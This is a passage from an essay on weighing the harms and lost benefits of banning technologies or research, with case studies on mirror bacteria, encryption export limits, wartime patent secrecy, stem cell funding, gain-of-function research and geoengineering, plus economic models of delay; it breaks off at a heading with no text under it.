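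In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, because they could evade many of the defences of humans, animals and plants (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host.

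Mirror bacteria could also spread outside the body. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They would have less food because many nutrients have the wrong handedness, but common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

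A laboratory could make its mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature. But evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and someone could remove it on purpose. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that removing it would take only moderate training in molecular biology, and that an extremist group might try. A well-meaning laboratory would already have done the harder work of creating the bacteria. Preventing the first mirror bacterium therefore prevents nearly all of the harm, whether from accidents or from misuse, so *h* is high as long as everyone complies.

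The loss of benefits from banning mirror bacteria looks small. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them only mildly. Mirror bacteria might help manufacture these molecules, but Adamala and colleagues point out that chemists can make them in other ways. They say mirror bacteria might also serve as living treatments, though there are alternatives for that too. They want to forbid research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They recommend no new restrictions on other work with mirror molecules, and they want most research on synthetic cells to continue.

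This assessment is more credible because some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most of the group began as sceptics. But nobody has observed the danger, and testing it directly would require making the organism.

### Where to draw the line

Most of the published dissent is about research that stops well short of creating a mirror bacterium. In *Nature*, the molecular biologist Ting Zhu (2025) called it uncontroversial to prohibit organisms that could endanger health or the environment, but premature to restrict basic research on mirror molecules. His laboratory makes such molecules, so he has both expertise and a stake in the question.

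Zhu's most important example is a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins in cells, and a mirror version would make mirror proteins. His group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016 and is still years from success. He expects that it could make only short proteins but would probably speed up drug discovery enormously. Chemists now have to put mirror proteins together piece by piece, and his group took nearly four years to make a single fragment of about 470 amino acids.

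The claim that people can easily do without mirror bacteria is weaker for large molecules, because existing methods of making them are a poor substitute. A mirror ribosome would be a much better substitute, so banning mirror ribosomes too would remove one of the reasons that a ban on the bacteria gives up few benefits.

But a mirror ribosome might also bring mirror bacteria closer. At a workshop in September 2025, Andrew Ellington suggested that making one might be a red line, because the ribosome could become part of a self-copying mixture of molecules, which someone could then enclose in a membrane. Other speakers thought that large technical obstacles would remain. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), the workshop's record, presents these as individual opinions, not a consensus.

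Each extension of a ban needs to pass the test separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban on mirror organisms prevents 80% of the harm from mirror biology and forfeits 2% of its benefits, and that adding mirror ribosomes raises these figures to 85% and 20%. The wider ban's *h*/*b* is still high, at 4.25, but the extension prevents only another 5% of the harm and forfeits another 18% of the benefits. The extension is worthwhile only if *H* is at least 3.6 times *B*, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

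The danger itself is also in dispute. Zhu notes that the sugars in bacteria are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA, so the immune system might react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to isolated mirror proteins. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes David Van Valen, the founder of a company that develops mirror-image drugs, who called most of the concerns "overblown". These doubts matter a lot in deciding whether to ban the ribosome, and much less in deciding whether to ban the bacteria. If banning the bacteria forfeits almost no benefits, even someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller than the warning suggests can support the ban.

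Zhu proposes waiting to impose legal limits until someone assembles the first ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he thinks governments would still have time to act. John Evans and four colleagues also prefer staged decisions to a ban, according to *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply to them in the same publication, praises this as a procedure for legitimate researchers but objects that it takes too little account of people who want to cause a catastrophe.

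Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, are more pessimistic about adjusting rules along the way. They expect few reliable warning signs, and they argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If they are right, Zhu's milestone would help only if it came well before the last dangerous step and governments acted on it quickly. Zhu's account of how hard that last step is gives some reason to think the milestone would come early enough, but nobody has yet built even the ordinary cell.

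Scientists seem to have voluntarily stopped trying to create mirror life. The two writers in Think Global Health knew of nobody still trying, and reported that after a meeting in February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that no one should create it unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. Even some defenders of dangerous virus research oppose it. According to Wain-Hobson in *More tedium to call out*, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded in June 2026 that making mirror organisms fails their criteria for acceptable experiments. Wain-Hobson, a critic, complains that the two had been fierce supporters of experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

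In July, the United States Government (2026) ended federal funding for research that includes creating mirror organisms, as part of a policy on high-risk biology. The policy does not make such research illegal. Congress would have to act to stop privately funded work, according to the policy. It also does not generally restrict purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents.

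Creating mirror organisms is much easier to ban than many other dangerous experiments, because hardly anyone would do it by accident while studying something else. The same policy also ends funding for work that is likely to make a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment and could have serious consequences for society. Ordinary research on disease can come close to that description, so projects that might fit it go to an independent panel, which should normally decide within 90 days.

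### Export limits on encryption

American limits on exporting encryption had nearly the opposite effect. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States classed it as a munition in 1954, like tanks and missiles, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. The limits were meant to stop foreign governments, and later criminals and terrorists, from hiding their communications.

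By the 1990s banks, online shops and their customers needed encryption too. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but companies often had to weaken the products they sold abroad. A common limit was a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key by running about 120 computers for eight days. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, has about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

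Anyone abroad who was determined to get strong encryption could get it. The mathematics had been in print since the 1970s, and a foreign intelligence service could hire its own mathematicians to apply it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP for free, and it soon spread around the world on the internet. Campaigners printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts to mock the export rules.

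Most honest users never looked for an alternative. They used whatever came with their browser, often without knowing it was weak. So careful wrongdoers had an excellent substitute, while ordinary customers had a poor one. For a ban to prevent much misuse while giving up few benefits, the reverse would have to be true. American companies also lost sales to foreign competitors who were free to offer something better.

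The limits were of some use, because many criminals are careless and for several years the rules kept strong encryption out of many products that people use without thinking. Intelligence agencies don't publish what they manage to read, so nobody outside them knows how much harm this prevented. But the limits affected careless criminals and careless customers alike, which suggests an *h*/*b* of around 1 for careless criminals, and the ratio was lower for careful ones. A ratio below 1 justifies a restriction only if encryption does more harm than good, which is very hard to believe of something that protects nearly every online payment.

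The substitute also did harm, because its weak encryption exposed people to thieves. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old, weak keys.

In 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed a more targeted measure, the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but gave the government a spare key that it could use with a court order. In principle, this would have let the government read criminals' messages while keeping honest users secure. But civil liberties groups and technology companies objected that it would make mass surveillance easier, and the government abandoned it in 1996. The chip would still have had the symmetry problem, since a criminal who knew about the spare key could have used PGP instead.

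### When knowledge helps attackers more than defenders

Encryption and mirror bacteria also differ in who can use the knowledge. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps people who want to do harm more than it helps those trying to stop them. Most of the same considerations apply to whether anyone should do the research at all.

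Attackers gain from a finding only if they would not have obtained it anyway and have the skill to use it. A government with first-rate laboratories may be able to discover it independently, and an amateur can't use it. The attackers who gain most can apply the finding but could not have discovered it themselves, which puts them in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The size of this zone depends on what researchers publish. A theoretical insight helps experts who had nearly worked it out, while finished code also helps people with much less skill.

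Researchers sometimes defend publishing something dangerous by saying another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A law has an advantage over individual restraint because it can impose that decision on the whole field, at least within the country that passes it.

Defenders gain if they learn something new from the finding, a good defence exists, and they can put it in place with little money or effort. Software flaws usually meet all three conditions. The maker can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet, so publicity tends to help defenders once the maker has had time to prepare. This assumes that the software's maintainers can keep up with the reports.

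Physical weaknesses are harder to fix than software flaws. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had come from computer security, where publishing a flaw was normal because people could fix it.

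Knowledge of how to enrich uranium is even more one-sided. If India and Pakistan had each received it in the 1960s, each would have become better able to destroy the other's cities but not much better able to protect its own. Shevlane and Dafoe do note that nuclear weapons can also deter an attack.

They thought that AI research was often more like the locks than the software, because the weaknesses it exposes can be hard to fix. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Because they set aside benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, their account helps to estimate *h* but not *b*.

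Their reasoning strongly favours openness about encryption, because the knowledge is a defence and the most capable attackers already had it. It favours restraint on mirror bacteria, because a working method would bring many more people into the Goldilocks zone and would help defenders much less. Adamala and colleagues say that scientists can study detection, immune reactions and possible treatments without making a mirror bacterium.

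### A ban has to beat the alternatives

Passing the test shows only that a ban is better than doing nothing, and there are usually other options. Society deals with most deliberate harm by punishing it or protecting people from it, while keeping the tools used to cause it legal.

In the opening example, a ban prevented 16 units of harm and gave up 15 units of benefit, for a net gain of 1. Suppose that stronger defences and better policing would prevent only 10 units of harm but give up only 2 units of benefit, for a net gain of 8. The ban is then the wrong choice, even though it passes the test and prevents more harm, because preventing the extra 6 units of harm means giving up another 13 units of benefit.

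Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call measures of this kind *adaptation*. They mean changes that reduce the damage from a technology without changing what it can do or who has it. For example, pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and road-safety campaigns, while people kept their cars. They describe three kinds of adaptation, which a company worried about password-stealing emails could combine:

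- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive, for instance by hiding employees' contact details or by making punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff and limit how many of them can open sensitive files.
- Remedy reduces the damage after a successful attack. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief doesn't know which to trust.

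These adaptation measures often place little burden on honest users, because they apply late in the Misuse Chain, when it is clearer who is doing harm. They also work when people get around a restriction. According to Bernardi and colleagues, training OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a rule that covers every model of a given ability has to apply to more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps to private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want adaptation alongside restrictions on AI.

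Liability can encourage other people to build the defences. American law generally limits cardholders' losses from credit-card fraud to $50, so banks bear most of the cost. Anderljung and Hazell note that this gives banks a reason to invest in security. Legislators didn't have to ban credit cards, and they left the choice of security methods to the banks, which know far more about fraud.

Liability works less well when nobody could pay for the harm. A laboratory that released a deadly mirror bacterium could not compensate the world, and the threat of prison would not deter someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible. Defences also look weak. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and viruses engineered to attack mirror bacteria, and concluded that nobody could use them widely enough to stop the bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems.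 Kalra and colleagues likewise advise the United States to treat these defences as a limited fallback. For mirror bacteria, the best alternative to a ban is therefore not much better than doing nothing.

Police had much better alternatives to the limits on encryption. They could still question witnesses, trace payments or get a warrant to search a suspect's computer, and none of this required anyone else to use a weak key.

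## Research bans and discoveries that nobody foresaw

People could name the benefits weighed so far, such as cheap freight and secure payments. A ban on research also forfeits the spillovers from discoveries that nobody has made yet, so the argument that bans forfeit little holds only if those spillovers are small.

After the Montreal Protocol, chemists could still study CFCs and test possible replacements against them. A ban on research would have stopped this work. Such a ban also keeps people from finding out how dangerous a technology is, so the government has worse evidence when it decides whether to keep the ban.

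The telegraph made weather forecasting possible, a benefit that was much harder to foresee than faster news and finance. According to Princeton CITP's *Serendipity*, a short post on the history of technology, people could previously do little more than watch the horizon for storms. With the telegraph, they could collect reports from distant towns, map wind and pressure, and work out what weather was coming. A regulator estimating the telegraph's benefits in its first years would probably have left out forecasting.

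The same regulator would also have missed unforeseen harms. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) gives the example of Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind both CFC refrigerants and leaded petrol. A ban on Midgley's research in the 1920s might have prevented damage to the ozone layer, which nobody had predicted. It might also have prevented a great deal of lead poisoning, which some doctors had predicted.

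Unforeseen benefits tend to outlast unforeseen harms, because people can keep a good invention indefinitely and give up a harmful one once they see the damage, as they eventually did with Thomas Midgley's leaded gasoline and CFCs. For most research, this is a reason to expect more good than harm from unforeseen results. The argument is much weaker for research that could produce something irreversible, such as an organism that spreads on its own.

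Nobody can count discoveries that didn't happen, so researchers have studied cases where a government restricted one field. They have compared the restricted field with similar work that stayed open, or with the same field before the restriction.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25 of those it received. The orders covered inventions in many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who received one could not get a patent, and risked up to two years in prison for telling anyone about the invention without permission. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945.

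In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross used this sudden end to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. Officials had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading. But an invention from 1940 usually stayed secret for years, while one from 1945 came out within months. Gross compared the secret patents from each year with open patents from the same year and field, and counted how often later patents cited them. If secrecy holds back follow-on work, the patents that stayed secret longest should have been cited least relative to their open counterparts.

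Gross found that later inventors built less on patents that had been kept secret for longer during the Second World War, at least when the patents belonged to firms that were not contractors to the government's wartime research agency. Judging by citations, later inventors were nearly 15% more likely to build on one of these firms' secret patents from 1945 than on one from 1940, relative to open patents. Gross found no such effect for the agency's contractors, who could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

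Most of this loss seems to have been temporary. The gap in citations appeared mainly in patents from three or four years later and then faded, so inventors apparently returned to these ideas once they could read about them. Products were delayed too. Chemical terms that first appeared in secret patents were almost completely missing from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, but not from its 1949 catalogue.

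However, some firms never went back. Gross compared firms that received secrecy orders on all their wartime applications in a field with firms that received hardly any. The first group became about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s, and still about 25 points less likely in the late 1950s. The initial effect was more than twice as large for small firms. Some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks it more likely that they changed their research.

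The orders did keep the inventions secret. New technical terms from secret patents rarely appeared in books or other patents during the war, and their use jumped after the war ended. How much the secrecy hindered the enemy is unknown.

Gross doesn't put a money value on the lost inventions. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests that the total loss may have been small, but he had no good comparison group for invention as a whole. A ban on research would also have gone further than the secrecy orders, which only stopped other people from using work the inventors had already done.

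### Limits on stem cell research

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. This makes them promising for treating disease, but scientists have usually had to destroy a human embryo to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to existing stocks of the cells, known as cell lines. Most of these lines had grown alongside mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them less useful for treatment. Research on new lines remained legal in most states with other funding.

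Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the limits prevented. They compared stem cells with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was also an American breakthrough of 1998 but faced no such limits. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted the later papers that cited them, in the United States and abroad. Foreign research was growing in both fields, but if American scientists fell further behind in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy probably caused the extra gap.

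They found that American output was about 51% lower than expected in 2001, 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. For 2007 on its own, the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

The recovery depended on private money and foreign colleagues. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this work physically separate from anything federally funded. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about a third on average but recovered almost completely, while other American institutions lost 46% and recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. Several states also promised funding, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

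These figures probably overstate the world's loss, because they compare American research with research elsewhere. If a laboratory in Israel did an experiment that a laboratory in Ohio would otherwise have done, America's share fell but the world still got the result. American scientists also seem to have switched to related work. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells for comparison, a clear gap remained only in 2002 and 2003. They think this is because scientists could easily move between the two fields.

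But the method misses entirely new lines of research that would not have cited the early papers. It also can't separate the policy's effect from that of the uncertainty before it, since scientists had been waiting since the 2000 election to learn what Bush would allow. A count of papers also doesn't show whether the limits delayed a cure.

Scientists eventually found a substitute for stem cells taken from embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells without using embryos, and a year later his team and an American one did the same with human cells. But Yamanaka had chosen which genes to try partly by drawing on studies of embryonic stem cells, mostly from mice. A ban on all embryonic stem cell research, including research on animals, might therefore have kept him from finding the substitute.

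### Rules on dangerous germs

In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress responded with strict rules for research on the most dangerous germs. Laboratories had to register, their staff had to pass background checks, and some people could no longer handle the germs.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws passed. More papers appeared each year under the laws and more scientists entered the field, but the research became much less efficient. Each $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and 3 afterwards, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Dias and colleagues estimated that such research became roughly two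 to five times as expensive overall.

The drop can't all be blamed on the rules. The government greatly increased its spending on biodefence after the attacks, and new laboratories cost a lot and take years to produce results. Some of the work may also have gone unpublished for security reasons. Even so, the rise in the number of papers doesn't show that the rules were harmless, because the same money might have paid for many more without the rules.

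A second dispute concerned *gain-of-function* experiments, which give a germ new abilities. In 2011 two teams reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work helps scientists recognise which wild viruses could start a pandemic. Critics replied that an accident during the research could cause a pandemic, and that scientists could answer most of the same questions with safer experiments.

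In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but officials later made exceptions for 10 of them. Some researchers, for example, needed to adapt the MERS virus to mice so they could test vaccines and treatments. Such defensive work can resemble the experiments people fear.

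The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began sending the riskiest proposals to a review committee. Eleven projects are too few for a comparison like the one for stem cells, and nobody knows what the researchers would have discovered or whether one of the projects would have led to an accident.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ended support for it in countries such as China and Iran. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis. Trump's order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the policy, which also ended funding for mirror organisms, did not appear until July 2026. For more than a year, scientists doing borderline work had to guess whether the restrictions applied to them.

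### Geoengineering

Research can also stall without a law or even an official pause. Some scientists think aircraft could cool the Earth by spraying tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This is the best-known form of *geoengineering*, the deliberate alteration of the planet's environment to counteract climate change. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), scientific journals published only one or two papers a year on the subject before 2006 because of a taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than 50 a year.

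AI Impacts reports that scientists tried to start two outdoor geoengineering experiments between 2010 and 2023 and that neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, governments rarely funded research on it, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments. Without experiments, nobody could learn much about how well the particles would work or what side effects they would have, and countries were unwilling to use an untested method. But in 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments, though none that would release particles into the upper atmosphere.

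AI Impacts estimates benefits of trillions of dollars a year, compared with a direct cost of only $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the spraying. Side effects such as weaker solar power and possibly smaller harvests could cost up to another $100 billion a year. If these figures are right, blocking the research could be one of the most costly precautionary decisions in history.

The estimate has serious weaknesses, though. AI Impacts writes that the risks are much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, but also that nobody has done enough research to know that they are small. It is hard to be confident of the first claim if the second is true. The figure for benefits is also right only if spraying would avoid most of the damage from climate change, but the particles would leave carbon dioxide in the air, where it would go on making the oceans more acidic. Countries can also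 cut emissions instead. This costs more, but it means that the loss from giving up geoengineering is smaller than the full damage from warming.

An example with invented numbers shows why the research could be valuable even if spraying looks like a bad idea. Suppose spraying is equally likely to bring 100 units of benefit or 120 units of harm. On average it loses 10 units, so a government that had to decide today should refuse. But if research could first reveal which outcome to expect, the government would spray only if it was beneficial, and would gain 50 units on average. Banning spraying until the research is done therefore gives up nothing, while banning the research gives up 50 units, less the cost of the experiments.

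Opponents of the research can accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because it assumes that governments would not spray if the results were bad. If the research created so much momentum that governments sprayed anyway, the average loss would be 10 units, and it would be better never to start the research. Many opponents also fear that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. AI Impacts doubts this, because countries' efforts already fall well short of what a rational plan would require. The dispute is therefore largely about how governments would behave, and experiments in the atmosphere could not settle that.

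### Choosing between two research paths

A ban on one line of research looks more attractive if scientists could pursue a safer one instead. Gans built a mathematical model of this choice with AI in mind, though it applies to any general-purpose technology. The technology can develop along path A, which suits some industries better, or path B, which suits others. Research can improve each path up to twice, by a fixed amount each time. Nobody knows at first whether either path is harmful, and people find out by using the technology.

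Suppose each success on path A adds 10 units of benefit, and people then discover that using A does 15 units of harm. After one success, A does more harm than good, and people should stop using it. After two, the benefit is 20 units, so using A leaves a net gain of 5. Further research can therefore make a harmful technology worth using even if it doesn't reduce the harm.

In the model, the best plan is sometimes to put more scientists on the path already known to be harmful, because the alternative might be no safer and is further behind. In the example, if nobody has made progress on B yet, this is true whenever B has more than a one-in-three chance of being equally harmful.

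But if A does 25 units of harm, even two successes leave a net loss of 5, and nothing can be gained by continuing. In the model, closing a path makes sense when its harm exceeds the most benefit that research could ever produce from it. Real governments would find this hard to check, because they don't know how many more improvements are possible. If A does only 5 units of harm, it is worth using after the first success, and a ban would be a mistake.

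Gans compares four policies for the middle case, in which A is harmful now but could become worth using. From best to worst, they are:

| Policy | What happens in the model |
|---|---|
| Liability for harm after it occurs | Users of both A and B take possible harm into account |
| Tax equal to A's known harm | People stop using A unless it improves enough, but ignore possible harm from B |
| Ban on using A | Research on A also stops, because nobody could sell the results |
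| Ban on research into A | People keep using the existing harmful version, which can no longer improve |

Liability can do better than the tax because the government can only tax harm it already knows about. A tax on A pushes people towards B, which might be just as bad. With liability, B's users know they will have to pay if B turns out to be harmful, so they adopt it more carefully. In some situations the two policies do equally well.

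The ranking depends on assumptions that don't fit every technology. The research ban comes last because people are already using a harmful version of A. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so a ban on trying to make one would not leave a harmful version in use. The model also treats misuse as part of a technology's fixed harm, but a terrorist would ignore both the tax and the threat of a lawsuit. Liability does at least as well as the tax even when firms can't pay for all the damage they cause, but the model assumes that people survive the harm, notice it and can change course.

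### Why general-purpose technologies are the worst candidates

In Gans's model, industries range from those for which path A is ideal and path B is useless to those for which the reverse is true. If both paths are equally advanced and harmless, closing B removes a third of the technology's total benefit. Half the industries lose nothing because they were already using A, while those that relied most on B lose almost everything.

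Banning an entire general-purpose technology would forfeit even more, because each use would need its own substitute. Without electricity, people could have lit their homes fairly well with gas, but they would have had nothing comparable to the telegraph or, later, the computer. Such a ban would also stop people in all these industries from inventing further uses.

The studies of stem cells and wartime patents probably understate the benefits lost under a lasting worldwide ban on a general-purpose technology. The losses they found were partly temporary because people could usually get around the restriction. Stem cell scientists could turn to donors, foreign colleagues or animal cells, and wartime inventors could read the secret patents after the war. A lasting worldwide ban would leave people with far fewer alternatives.

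A ban on a technology that is used everywhere may still be justified, because its harms can be just as widespread, but those harms have to be very large. Much less harm is enough to justify banning one dangerous line of research within a broad field. Biologists can give up mirror bacteria, for example, and still use nearly all the methods of synthetic biology.

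## Delay, permanent loss and the value of waiting to learn

The fourth premise is that governments can lift a mistaken ban, so the ban only delays the technology's benefits. A delay may do little harm, depending on what the technology is for and what people do with the time. Some governments never lift the ban.

### The arithmetic of delay

People usually value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists express this with a *discount rate*, ρ. If ρ is 5%, a benefit worth 100 today is worth about 95 if it comes a year later.

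Take a technology whose yearly benefits would start now and grow at a rate *g*, which is lower than ρ. If a ban makes the whole stream start *T* years late, every benefit arrives *T* years after it otherwise would have, and the share of the total value lost is

*b* = 1 − e^(−ρ*T*)

where e is about 2.718. At 5%, a two-year ban forfeits 9.5% of the technology's value.

Sometimes the technology catches up as soon as the ban ends, so that in its third year it is as good as it would have been without the ban. People then lose only the first two years of benefits. Each later year's benefits are larger by *g* but discounted by ρ, so the share lost is

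*b* = 1 − e^(−(ρ−*g*)*T*)

With growth of 3%, the two-year ban forfeits only 3.9%. Longer bans forfeit much more:

| Length of ban | Share lost if the benefits start late | Share lost if the technology catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 39% | 18% |
| 30 years | 78% | 45% |

A ban on use is closer to the catch-up case because researchers can keep improving the technology during the ban, while a ban on research is closer to the late start. A research ban can be worse than a late start if the researchers move to other fields. Some firms that received secrecy orders during the Second World War, for example, never returned to their old fields.

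The formulas apply to harm as well as benefits. If a ban delays everything by two years and changes nothing else, *h* equals *b*. A temporary ban on a technology that does more good than harm therefore makes sense only if people use the time to learn how dangerous it is or to make it safer.

### Trials that infect volunteers

The formulas also assume that the people who would have benefited are still alive when the ban ends, but in a pandemic many of them die before then.

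Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it to thousands of people and waiting for some to catch the disease in daily life. Pfizer and BioNTech began such a trial of their COVID-19 vaccine in late July 2020, with about 44,000 people, and had their first results in November. Researchers could instead have vaccinated a small group of healthy young people and infected them on purpose, which can show within weeks whether a vaccine works. Tens of thousands volunteered. But many regulators and ethicists thought the risk was too great while doctors had no reliable treatment, and nobody tested a COVID-19 vaccine this way before the first ones were in use.

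Suppose a vaccine would save lives at a steady rate for two years, after which the pandemic would die down anyway. Delaying it by a month forfeits one twenty-fourth of its value, or 4.2%, because vaccinating everyone later can't save the people who died in that month. By the first formula, the loss would be only 0.4%, a tenth as much.

In early 2021 COVID-19 was killing more than 10,000 people a day by official counts, or over 300,000 a month. Approving vaccines a month sooner would have saved only some of them, because factories had few doses at first. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might not have saved a month either, since scientists first had to grow a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. AI Impacts' guess that caution about such trials led to 100,000 to 1 million deaths is plausible at the lower end, but the upper end would require a longer delay or a much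 faster supply of doses. The first such COVID-19 trial, run in London in 2021 to study the infection itself, exposed 36 young adults to the virus, and none became seriously ill.

### Waiting for signs of danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) worked out how long society should wait for signs of danger before it uses a new technology widely. In their model, every industry starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that is improving faster. The new technology is dangerous with probability μ. If it is, a disaster will reveal that it has many harmful uses, and the disaster arrives at a rate of λ a year. Industries that have switched then try to go back, but each has a probability η of being stuck with the new technology and suffering the damage for ever.

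An industry should switch when

α*Q*₁ − *Q*₀ > μλη × [ *Q*₀/(ρ − *g*₀) + (δ − α)*Q*₁/(ρ − *g*₁) ]

*Q*₀ and *Q*₁ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and *g*₀ and *g*₁ are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the industry, and δ measures how much damage it would do there. The left side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that the industry gets stuck this year. The bracket is the resulting loss, which is everything the old technology would have produced from then on, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

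Suppose that *Q*₀ is 1, *Q*₁ is 1.2, α is 1, δ is 1.5, λ is 0.1 and η is 0.5. The old technology grows at 2% a year, the new one at 3%, and ρ is 5%. Switching gains 0.2 a year. Being stuck means losing 1/0.03 = 33.3 in output and suffering 0.6/0.02 = 30 in net damage, a total loss of 63.3. The chance of getting stuck this year is 0.05 × μ, so the industry should switch only if μ is below 0.2/(0.05 × 63.3), or about 6.3%.

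If the new technology grows at 4% instead, the net damage doubles to 60 and the industry should switch only if μ is below about 4.3%. The threshold falls even though faster growth makes the technology more valuable, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and being stuck with it becomes worse. Waiting also forfeits less of the technology's value. By the catch-up formula, a two-year delay loses 3.9% of it at 3% growth and only 2.0% at 4%. As the growth rate approaches ρ, adoption should fall almost to zero.

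The stricter threshold lengthens the wait by less than one might expect. Each year without a disaster makes danger less likely. If μ starts at 20%, it falls to about 8% after ten years without one. The new technology's advantage over the old one also grows, which makes switching more attractive. With these numbers, the industry should switch after about nine years at 3% growth and about ten years at 4%.

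Industries should not all adopt the technology at once, because it could do more damage in some than in others. Those where the potential damage is small should go first, and the others should follow at a growing pace as the years pass without a disaster. In an example based on AI, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set the potential damage at between one and five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

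These very long delays come from strong assumptions. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the result supports delaying use but gives little support to a ban on research. People learn whether the technology is dangerous only as time passes, and using it neither causes the disaster nor reveals anything about the risk. If every industry could switch back to the old technology after a disaster, η would be zero and there would be no reason to wait. The effect of faster growth depends on the damage being larger than the technology's output. If the two were equal (δ = 1), the threshold would be 12% at any growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption could be best if rules could prevent misuse, and that nobody knows the true values of these parameters.

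The model gives a clearer reason to doubt that companies will wait long enough. A company that would bear only two-thirds of the damage (1 instead of 1.5) would switch once μ fell below 12%, although society would do better if it waited until μ fell to 6.3%. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by banning the technology until a set date in the industries where it could do the most damage and allowing it in the others. Such a ban has a much smaller *b* than a general one because the safest uses continue.

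### Learning by using

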